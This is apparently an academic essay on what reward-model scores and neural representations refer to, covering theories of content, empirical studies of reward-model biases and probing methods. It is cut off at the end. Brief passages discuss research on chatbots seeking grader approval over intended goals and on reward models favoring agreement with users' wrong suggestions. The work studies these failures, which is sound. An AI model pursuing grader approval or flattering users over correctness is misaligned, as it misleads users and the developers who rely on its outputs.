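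The reward model itself looks more like the pretrained model. Suppose raters prefer an answer with a wrong dose because the mistake is hard to spot. Training raises that answer's score just as it would for a correct answer. A pellet gives a frog no food, so catching one doesn't help maintain the frog's habit of snapping. But a bad answer that raters prefer does help maintain the reward model's habit of scoring such answers highly. This suggests that the reward model's task is to predict choices, and that quality matters only so far as it influences them. Someone who thinks the task is to track quality could reply that raters often choose answers for their accuracy, so accuracy is part of the explanation. The same reply would work for pretraining, though, since people often write "Warsaw" because it is Poland's capital.

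Developers also discard reward models that produce bad chatbots, and this selection could give the score another function. Søgaard (2025) notes a similar ambiguity in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, since language models learn by predicting words but people also select them for their abilities. If developers checked chatbots' medical answers against clinical evidence and kept only the reward models that led to accurate answers, accuracy might become part of the score's function. Choosing among reward models by asking the same raters again would not have this effect.

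### Patterns that the system uses

Williams shares Newman's worry that matching patterns are too easy to find. He imagines that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain does not represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with its success at anything. Williams argues that a structural correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. Processing inside the system must depend on the relations between its states, and success at the system's task must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world.

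The connections between some cells in a rat's brain may both match the layout of its surroundings and help it navigate. Each of these "place cells" is most active in one location, and cells for neighboring locations tend to have strong connections. Some models of navigation propose that the rat uses these connections to find short routes, which would work only if they match the layout of the places. By contrast, if some neurons were slightly redder than others, their colors might also match a pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colors.

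A face network's output depends only on whether the distance between two vectors is above or below the threshold. Suppose Ana's region is closer to Ben's than to Carla's, and all three are farther apart than the threshold. Swapping Ben's and Carla's regions would not change any decision about these people. So even if the distances between regions matched colleagues' ratings of who resembles whom, a network that only verifies faces would not be using that match. On Williams's account, the distances would therefore not represent resemblance. They might if someone used the same vectors to search for lookalikes and the quality of the results depended on the match.

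Differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt affect how a chatbot changes during training, so the order of the scores matters. That order might match the raters' preferences, the quality of the answers, or both. Williams faces a similar choice between facts about the world and statistics about words. A language model's states for countries and cities may match the relation between countries and their capitals, or how often people mention each city with each country. These would differ for Australia if people mention Sydney with it more often than Canberra.

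Williams proposes changing a model's internal states to match one pattern more closely, then the other, to see which change improves performance more. He discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a model's internal states away from those corresponding to a city's true location. The model then became much worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival pattern of word statistics, and they scored answers against the facts. Williams argues that they should have measured how probable the answers were as continuations of the text, because the models had learned only to predict words.

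This test can't show what a reward model's final score represents, because if success means predicting choices, moving the scores toward the raters' preferences improves success by definition. The test could help show what states inside the model represent. Suppose one internal direction orders medical answers by something like accuracy. Researchers could change each answer's position along it to match either the answer's true accuracy or how accurate it looks to raters. If matching true accuracy led to better predictions of choices, that would support the view that the direction represents accuracy.

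Søgaard is more optimistic about correspondence. He argues that Newman's objection fails for language models because the distance between their vectors is a fixed measure, and because a "world model" by definition contains only relations that people can interpret. The fixed measure determines the relation in the model, but Newman's concern was that we can choose any relation we like in the world. Requiring relations to be interpretable restricts that choice, but it needs a reason why relations that people recognize should count for more than others, much as Lewis's reply to Putnam needs natural properties. Søgaard also cites the kind of evidence Williams asks for, studies in which models perform better when their structure matches other languages or databases of facts more closely, although better training could improve both the match and the performance.

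### The history of words

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) describes a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave tracks in the shape of the same sentence, the tracks would not refer to anyone.

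Luke's word differs because a chain of earlier uses connects it to Peano. Experts can also help to fix reference, since someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with the word "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen note that language models learn from words with the same kind of history. A model may never have had contact with Peano, but neither has Luke. They also imagine a man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If he learned to converse normally, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber.

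Mandelkern and Linzen aim to show that learning only from text does not by itself prevent a model's words from referring. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. They allow that a speaker may need to belong to a community that uses the word, or to intend, at least implicitly, to use it as others do, and they leave open whether models meet these conditions.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in the same journal, Ostertag argues that a word's causal history does not fully determine what it refers to. The history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's imaginary planet, because XYZ played no part in the word's history on Earth. But oxygen was present every time somebody used "water" for a sample of H₂O, so the history includes both and provides no difference between them that could explain why the word refers to H₂O and not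 to oxygen.

Ostertag argues that deferring to chemists would not by itself restrict ordinary speakers' use of "water" to pure H₂O, because chemists also use the word for drinking water, and even in the laboratory its exact meaning varies with the experiment. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, which seems to require the beliefs and abilities that a purely historical theory was meant to do without. He adds that Kripke, whose work inspired such theories, thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

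Ana's glasses raise the same problem as the oxygen, since they were in every photograph of her. Comparison labels can separate Ana from her glasses, because a photograph of Ben in the same glasses would be labeled "different" when paired with one of Ana. But if that label makes the representation refer to Ana, then reference depends partly on what the network learned to tell apart, not only on where its photographs came from.

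The theories can disagree sharply about Vong and colleagues' shuffled control, whose training text came from the same conversations as the original model's. If a word's history is enough for it to refer, then "ball" refers to balls in both models, although the control barely does better than chance at finding a ball among four pictures. On an informational or functional theory, only the original model's vector for "ball" plausibly represents balls. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that a network that only matches words to pictures is not part of a speech community, so neither model's words refer. That would be consistent, but reference would then depend largely on belonging to a speech community, when it had seemed to depend on the word's history.

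When a face network is trained on pairs of photographs labeled "same" or "different", the labels don't include names for the people shown, even if the clerk who labeled the pairs looked up Ana's name. But a photograph is of Ana because she stood in front of the camera, even if it looks more like her sister. A historical theory of reference could extend this link to the vector the network computes from the photograph, but it would still face the qua-problem, which is how to determine which of the vector's causes the vector is about.

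A reward model takes in words that have a history of use, but its output is a number. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise a similar problem with an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Part of the bank's answer is that programmers trained the network to reproduce scores that human assessors had given earlier applicants. With different training data, the same network could have learned to assess political affiliation instead.

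SmartCredit's score might inherit its meaning from the assessors' scores, which already had one. A reward model has no earlier scores to inherit a meaning from, because its raters only choose between answers. At most, the order of its scores could inherit the meaning of "better" in the raters' instructions. If the instructions asked for the more helpful answer, that would be some reason to read a higher score as "more helpful", but it would not give a meaning to a score of 5 or to a comparison between the scores of answers to different prompts.

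### Human feedback

Some philosophers think feedback from people connects a model's words to the world. According to Søgaard, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots can acquire concepts that refer to the same things as people's words, because they rely on what people tell them about particular parts of the world. To do this, a chatbot must be disposed to stop applying a concept to something when it learns that experts don't. It must also treat repeated uses of a word as being about the same thing, and its states must vary with that thing. Søgaard attributes a similar view to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose 2023 paper is about the "vector grounding problem", the question of how a model's vectors can be about anything outside the model.

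Søgaard objects that models without this feedback seem to meet all three conditions, if the people who wrote their training text count as experts. He also imagines a language model that already performs so well that training on feedback leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after feedback are identical, but only the second would refer. If people then made thousands of copies of each, only copies of the second would refer, which Søgaard finds absurd because the copies differ only in where they came from.

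The objection is weaker than it looks, because a historical theory is supposed to give different referents to things that are alike inside, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still counterfeit because of how it was made. On Shea's account, feedback can also give a behavior its function by maintaining that behavior, so feedback might still count even if it led to no corrections. But it does seem implausible that such a small difference in history should decide whether a model refers to anything at all. Søgaard prefers a mixed view in which internal structure and outside causes both contribute, with structure mattering more for words such as color terms and history mattering more for names.

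A reward model receives people's choices directly, while the chatbot usually receives them only through the reward model's scores. But these choices correct a model only crudely. If a rater prefers one 200-word answer to another, the label doesn't show whether a name, a date or the tone made the difference. A finished reward model also can't defer to anyone, so it will keep giving high scores to an outdated treatment until developers retrain it. Same-or-different labels are more specific in one respect, because they concern a single relation between two photographs. Correcting a wrong match shows that the photographs are of two different people, but not who either of them is.

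### Meaning without reference

A representation might be meaningful without referring to anything. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role and that reference is only one optional part of that role. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it could apply to, such as glass stamps or stamps that exist only online. All of these stamps share a relation to payment, letters and delivery.

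Piantadosi and Hill were answering a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus listens in on telegraph messages between two people on separate islands. It learns to imitate their replies but could not pick out a coconut, because it has never encountered one together with the word. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning, including what coconuts look like. They argue that it can still have some of the meaning, since people used the word "water" meaningfully before anyone knew its chemical composition.

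Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't tell what a system means from its training data, design or loss function, because these may not reveal how its internal states relate to one another. Functional and historical theories conflict with this view because they treat how a state came about as part of what gives it content. Piantadosi and Hill also say that the right relations between concepts allow someone to determine what the concepts refer to. Putnam's argument challenges that claim if the relations are only among concepts. It has less force if a concept's role also includes perception, as Piantadosi and Hill allow for some concepts.

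The view is easier to apply to language models than to face networks, whose vectors have few relations to other states. A reward model built on a language model may have many relations among its states for "dose", "patient" and "overdose", and on this view those states could be meaningful without any link to real patients. But a developer who uses the score to train a medical chatbot needs to know whether high-scoring answers give safe doses, which depends on the drugs and the patients as well as on the relations among the model's states.

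## What reward models turn out to track

Reward scores depend on whether an answer is correct, but also on its length, its wording, whether it agrees with the user, and which language model the developers started from. Most of these other influences look like error in a score that otherwise follows the raters' choices. In one experiment, though, the score followed particular words instead of the answers' meaning. None of the studies shows that a finished model's score has no determinate reference.

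### Four hypotheses about the score

A reward score might track the quality of an answer, the raters' approval of it, or surface features, such as length, that correlated with approval in the training data. It might also reflect values that the underlying language model learned in pretraining, such as a leaning toward freedom over love. A score can combine several of these influences.

Good answers usually win approval, so ordinary examples rarely separate the hypotheses. The table lists findings that would.

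| Hypotheses | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Quality or approval | Whether the score falls when an answer contains an error that raters miss |
| Quality or surface features | Whether the score changes when an answer gets longer but no better |
| Quality or pretrained values | Whether a correct answer scores highest even if the pretrained model leaned toward a wrong one |
| Approval or surface features | Whether the longer answer still scores higher when raters chose the shorter one |
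| Approval or pretrained values | Whether reward models trained on the same choices score answers differently if they start from different language models |
| Surface features or pretrained values | Whether the leaning was there before training on comparisons |

Quality and approval are the hardest to separate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for trained chatbots. A chatbot that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The method therefore trains the chatbot on synthetic documents that describe the grader as rewarding behavior that conflicts with what users or developers want. For a reward model, the equivalent test would use answers that raters like but experts know to be wrong.

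Even a clear result needs interpreting, as in the example of the dogs and coyotes. If a long answer with the wrong dose gets a high score, the score may represent approval, but inaccurately for this answer, or it may represent length accurately. There may also be no fact about which it represents.

On Shea's account, a score that departs from the raters' choices would be an error, while on an informational theory, a score that keeps following length is more likely to represent length. What the score represents would be indeterminate only if neither the model's behavior nor its history could distinguish between two candidates, so a mixture of influences is not enough.

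### What the language model supplies

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models with public weights. Six started from Meta's Llama language models and four from Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's scores for 263 possible answers. They used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of "agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family".

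Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

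The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were not giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst thing, so those scores may have little to do with the question.

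The ten models came from several developers and differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the beginning and narrowed during the first third of training, but it did not close.

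In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to even out the difference between the reward models that started from Llama and Gemma. One that started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from both at that point. Two reward models from other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

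The leanings were already there before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to the same words, they found the same split. They also turned the difference between two language models into a score. If one model gives a word probability p and the other gives it probability q, the score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

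For example, if Gemma answered "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20% of the time, the score would be 0.4 × log(1/3), or −0.44. The factor ½(p + q) removes the influence of words that neither model would use. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but its score is almost zero. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

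This is good evidence that pretraining determines the rankings that preference labels leave open. Raters presumably rarely choose between "freedom" and "love" as answers, so their comparisons do little to change the order the language model started with. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons of the right kind would eventually determine the order, which fits the finding that the gap narrows with more data.

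The two reward models order the words differently even though they were trained on the same choices. Each finished model has a definite order, just as one unit can respond to Ana in one network and to Ben in another, so the disagreement is not evidence that reference is indeterminate in either model. It is hard to call either order an error about quality, because there is no correct order. But the scores can't simply be tracking the raters' approval, since the raters' choices don't explain why the models disagree.

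One-word answers are also unusual for a chatbot. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer answers, but nobody has shown how much these leanings affect the score of a full page of medical advice.

Approval also depends on who gives it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favor a particular group's preferences did not fully correct this. A poor match with one group is consistent with the approval hypothesis if the raters came from other groups, but it is equally consistent with the model having inherited its opinions from pretraining. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the opinions of the actual raters.

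### Recalled and unfamiliar comparisons

A reward model can predict a rater's choice because it trained on that comparison or because it learned something that applies to new ones. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated these explanations by training the same small model on 25 different subsets of the data. For each comparison, they took the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the rater's choice and subtracted the average for the five models not trained on it. If the averages were 0.9 and 0.4, the difference of 0.5 would mean that the model had largely memorized that choice.

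The study used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons, with answers from 21 chatbots. Community has 137,000, and the competing answers to each prompt all come from one chatbot. Software labeled every answer with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. These features, together with information about the users and chatbots, explained 52% of the variation in performance on unfamiliar comparisons in PRISM and 38% in Community.

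In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, so it must have recognized their styles. It tended to give higher scores to the chatbots people liked. When a rater preferred an answer from an unpopular chatbot, the model did moderately worse if it had trained on that comparison and much worse if it had not.

Length and compliance had similar effects. The model did well on unfamiliar comparisons when the rater had chosen the longer answer or the one that did what the user asked, but it had to memorize the cases where the rater chose a brief answer or a refusal. In Community, it also did worse on unfamiliar comparisons from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these users were recruited in a second round, so the researchers attribute this to how the dataset was assembled.

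The model also memorized many easy comparisons, in which people rated one answer far above the other. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain this, because training can keep lowering it by widening the gap between answers that are already in the right order. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher. A large gap between two answers seen in training may therefore reflect memorization more than how strongly people preferred one.

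Verhoeven and colleagues warn that these are associations, and they did not test causes by changing the model's internal states. Each comparison was missing from only five runs, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

A reward model's score often follows length or style, so its behavior distinguishes between the candidates for what it represents, and this isn't a case of indeterminacy. The score seems best described as representing approval but sometimes getting it wrong. Unfamiliar comparisons in which raters chose the shorter answer are like the photographs of Ana without her glasses. No single feature accounts for the score, and when a comparison goes against the usual pattern, training pushes the score back toward the raters' choice.

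### Removing a bias from the score

If a reward model's score is a sound judgment plus an adjustment for length, it should be possible to remove the adjustment and keep the judgment. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each bias, they found the average difference in internal activations between two sets of answers, such as long and short ones, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score.

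One test for length bias used grade-school math questions with concise correct answers, wordy correct answers, and incorrect answers. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds averaged under 190. An unbiased model should rank a correct answer above an incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa ranked the correct answer higher far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

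Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of bias. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer but not the wrong one lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. With the corresponding direction removed, the models tended to score the direct version higher for questions they got right and the hedged version higher for questions they got wrong. So the models contained some information about their own reliability that the penalty for hedging had hidden. All five models also favored options in certain positions in a list, and removing the direction for position reduced this effect significantly in three of them.

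The method failed when applied to agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model then agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
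| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A score that tracked only correctness would give 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for correct ones, and one that tracked only agreement would give 100% for both. The newer models fall in between. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce their support for wrong suggestions without also reducing their support for correct ones or causing other problems.

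Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to style as too complex for this method. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others. This measure's correlation with the reward score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4. This agrees with Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that scores depend on which chatbot wrote the answer.

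The length and hedging biases look like plain error, because removing them leaves the ranking of answers about as accurate as before. Agreement with the user is closer to a case of indeterminacy, since a model might have one internal state for "correct or endorsed by the user" and no separate state for either. The failure to separate correctness from endorsement along one direction doesn't establish this, because the model could still distinguish them in a more complicated way. The newer models often reject wrong suggestions, so something in them distinguishes the two.

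These experiments give more direct evidence about quality than most, because people can check the answers to math and factual questions. But they don't separate quality from approval, because nobody asked the raters whose comparisons trained these models whether they would also have chosen a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one.

### One set of labels and two kinds of reward model

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can learn different properties if their designs differ. An explicit reward model computes its score from a language model's final internal vector, while an implicit one uses the probabilities the language model assigns to answers, as in direct preference optimization. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models with the same data and loss.

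In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which they marked as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. The researchers then tested the models on paraphrases of the answers. The explicit models still got every comparison right, while the implicit models got only about 2% right.

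Part of the reason is visible in a simpler case, in which answers are single words and the language model's internal vectors stay fixed. Let h be the vector for the prompt and let uₐ be the weights for word a. Then

log π(a) − log π(b) = (uₐ − u_b)·h,

where π(a) is the probability of answering with a. Training on a comparison between a and b therefore changes only the weights for those two words. Suppose c and d never appear in the training data. Their weights stay as they were, so the ratio of their probabilities is still what it was in the reference model, and their implicit rewards are equal. The model can only guess between them. Brugiapaglia and colleagues' networks failed on new letters for much the same reason.

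An explicit reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so if "sure" has nearly the same internal vector as "yes", raising the score of "yes" also raises the score of "sure". The model learns that the two words mean the same thing from pretraining, not from the comparisons. Pretraining helps here, but in the case of "freedom" and "love" it introduced a leaning that nobody had asked for.

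On longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could replace it, often including its synonyms. A paraphrase of a preferred answer can therefore get a lower reward than a paraphrase of a rejected one.

Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new comparisons, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not produce a single correct route.

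The difference was smaller with ordinary chat data. Explicit models usually did better on familiar kinds of answers and on paraphrased or translated answers. When the test moved from chat to math or code, implicit models did as well or better.

The paraphrase experiment is the strongest case for determinate reference to the wrong property. Meaning and wording always went together in training, and the paraphrases separated them. A score that tracked agreement would have ranked the paraphrases correctly. The implicit models ranked nearly all of them the wrong way round, which is hard to treat as a few errors about agreement. Someone who holds Shea's view could still call every reversal an error, since the researchers chose the labels according to agreement. Either way, the labels fit both properties equally well, and the model's design determined which one its score followed.

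### Whether a score's name matches what it measures

Some developers try to make reward models easier to check by having them produce several named scores. ArmoRM, one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues compared, has 19 outputs, or "heads", with names such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity". A small network combines these outputs into a final score, with weights that depend on the prompt.

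An informal audit of ArmoRM that has not been peer reviewed used pairs of answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five properties. The answers in each pair differed by at least 2 points on one property and by at most 1 on each of the others. The verbosity head scored the wordier answer higher 95% of the time, and the complexity head scored the more complex answer higher 86% of the time, though on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness head scored the more helpful answer higher only 67% of the time. The name "verbosity" therefore seems accurate, but "helpfulness" describes its head only loosely.

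The helpfulness and correctness heads also had a correlation of 0.94 across ordinary answers, so it is hard to tell from those answers whether the two heads measure different things. The correlation alone doesn't make either name wrong, because correct answers are usually more helpful.

The audit's results were much less favorable on general preference data, where the verbosity head agreed with the raters' choices only 39% of the time and the helpfulness head 43%. These low rates are weak evidence that the heads are misnamed, because agreement with an overall preference tests whether people value a property, not whether a head measures it. A head that measured length perfectly would still score the longer answer higher when raters preferred the shorter one. The data also mixed choices of the more helpful answer with choices of the less harmful one, and a refusal can be the less harmful answer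 without being helpful.

Probes can test for such properties in models that output only one score. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks, each for a different dimension of preference. It found that reward models have difficulty capturing several dimensions at once. Reward models that did better on the benchmark also tended to produce better-aligned chatbots, which suggests the probes detect something useful.

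As with other probes, a good result doesn't show that the final score uses the information. Wang and colleagues also developed a method for identifying the dimensions a model uses in a particular prediction. But if the examples used to find a "helpfulness" dimension were also the more correct ones, this method would not show whether "helpfulness" is the right name for it.

Neither the audit nor MRMBench shows that these scores lack a determinate reference. The helpfulness head's wrong choices may be errors about helpfulness, or the head may be measuring an unnamed blend of helpfulness and correctness. The audit's pairs can't fully separate helpfulness from correctness, because their other ratings could differ by a point. A better test would use answers that are more helpful but less correct, such as clear first-aid instructions with one wrong detail.

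## What interpretability methods can show about reference

Interpretability researchers study a trained network by reading or changing its internal states. These methods can show what information a state carries and whether the network uses it. If two properties coincided in training, researchers can also find out which one a state tracks, but only by testing the network on inputs where the two don't coincide. The names for these properties always come from people who already know what the inputs show.

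| Method | What the researcher supplies | A change to the model that it can miss | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels | Activations and named examples | Rotating the activations and adjusting the next layer to match | The state carries information about the named property |
| Contrast-consistent search | Activations for pairs of opposite answers | Reversing the direction that separates true from false | Some feature separates the two answers |
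| Sparse autoencoder | Activations alone | Rotating the activations | The activations are close to sums of a few recurring directions |
| Intervention | A state to change and a result to measure | Adding a backup that hides the state's contribution | The state affects the result |
| Causal abstraction | An algorithm and a mapping from the network to its steps | Moving a step to a later layer, if the mapping can perform the step itself | The network behaves as if it followed the algorithm |

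None of these methods can detect a reinterpretation of the kind Putnam described, because it changes nothing in the network.

### Probes and the names they bring in

Suppose a researcher takes a digit classifier that learned only from pair labels and trains a probe on its activations for images that she has labeled "three", "eight" and so on. The activations distinguish threes from eights, but the words come from the researcher, as they did when researchers matched such a classifier's outputs to digits. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) counts any readout that an auditor adds as part of the measuring instrument, so the readout's accuracy does not show that the system itself interprets its states that way.

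A linear probe also can't detect a rotation of the activations, because rotating its weights the same way leaves their dot product unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare what contrastive encoders encode by retraining the probe for each one, even though the encoders' axes differ. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show that any one axis has a special meaning.

A more common worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading information already in the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorize that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" even if the vector contained no information about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabeling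 the whole collection accordingly, and training a second probe on the new labels. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorizing words could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging, at similar accuracy.

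The equivalent for a face network would be a probe for beards. If the training data included several photographs of each person, the probe could learn who has a beard by recognizing the people. A control task would give each person a random "yes" or "no" label that stays the same in all their photographs.

A control for a probe has to test for the specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control tested for this shortcut by giving all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe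 can distinguish successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference, called selectivity, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Control tasks use random labels to measure what a probe can learn unaided, which works only if the activations carry no information that helps predict those labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe got 74.48% of random part-of-speech labels right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually carry information about which word the model is processing, and that is all a probe needs to look up the word's random label.

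When another property coincides with the target, high selectivity doesn't show which of the two a representation encodes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong in such cases. For example, a probe trained to detect Ana on photographs in which she alone wears green glasses could be highly selective even if the network encoded only the glasses. A control with random labels can't distinguish the face from the glasses, because the labels for both are the same.

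### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to find a particular property without naming it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to recover what a language model has learned about the truth, even when the model's output is false. Each yes-or-no question is turned into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The probe is trained without the correct answers, using only the fact that one text in each pair is true and the other false, which amounts to labeling each pair "different".

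The researchers recorded the model's activations for every text. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. A linear probe then turned each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", the loss for the question is

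L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, so it penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. After training, the probe answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before each question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, putting correct answers there had a similar effect, so the result does not clearly show that the model was imitating the false answers while still representing the true ones.

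The loss does not determine which side is true, because a perfect probe for truth and a perfect probe for falsehood both have zero loss. Reversing the sign of all the probe's weights turns one into the other by changing every probability p to 1 − p. The first term stays the same because 1 − p⁺ − p⁻ has the same square as p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. If the loss was zero, each pair had one probability of 0 and one of 1, so swapping them leaves the second term at zero too.

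Away from the optimum, the original formula is lopsided. The exchange turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, for which the loss is 0.02 instead of 0.05. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this by replacing the second term with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

Both pairs of probabilities then have a loss of 0.02, and the exchange makes no difference for any probe.

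Burns and colleagues scored CCS by trying both ways of naming the sides and reporting the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also suggested a way to name the sides without those answers. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "Paris is in Spain" on the other. Joining the two sentences with "and" makes a false sentence, so the side where the probe puts the new sentence must be the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

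This works only if the researcher knows what "and" means. If it meant "or", the joined sentence would be true, and the researcher would assign the opposite names from the same result. This is because exchanging true and false turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". Quine's linguist had this difficulty with the word "same", but a researcher who speaks English can reasonably rely on knowing "and".

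### Any feature of the question can reach the optimum

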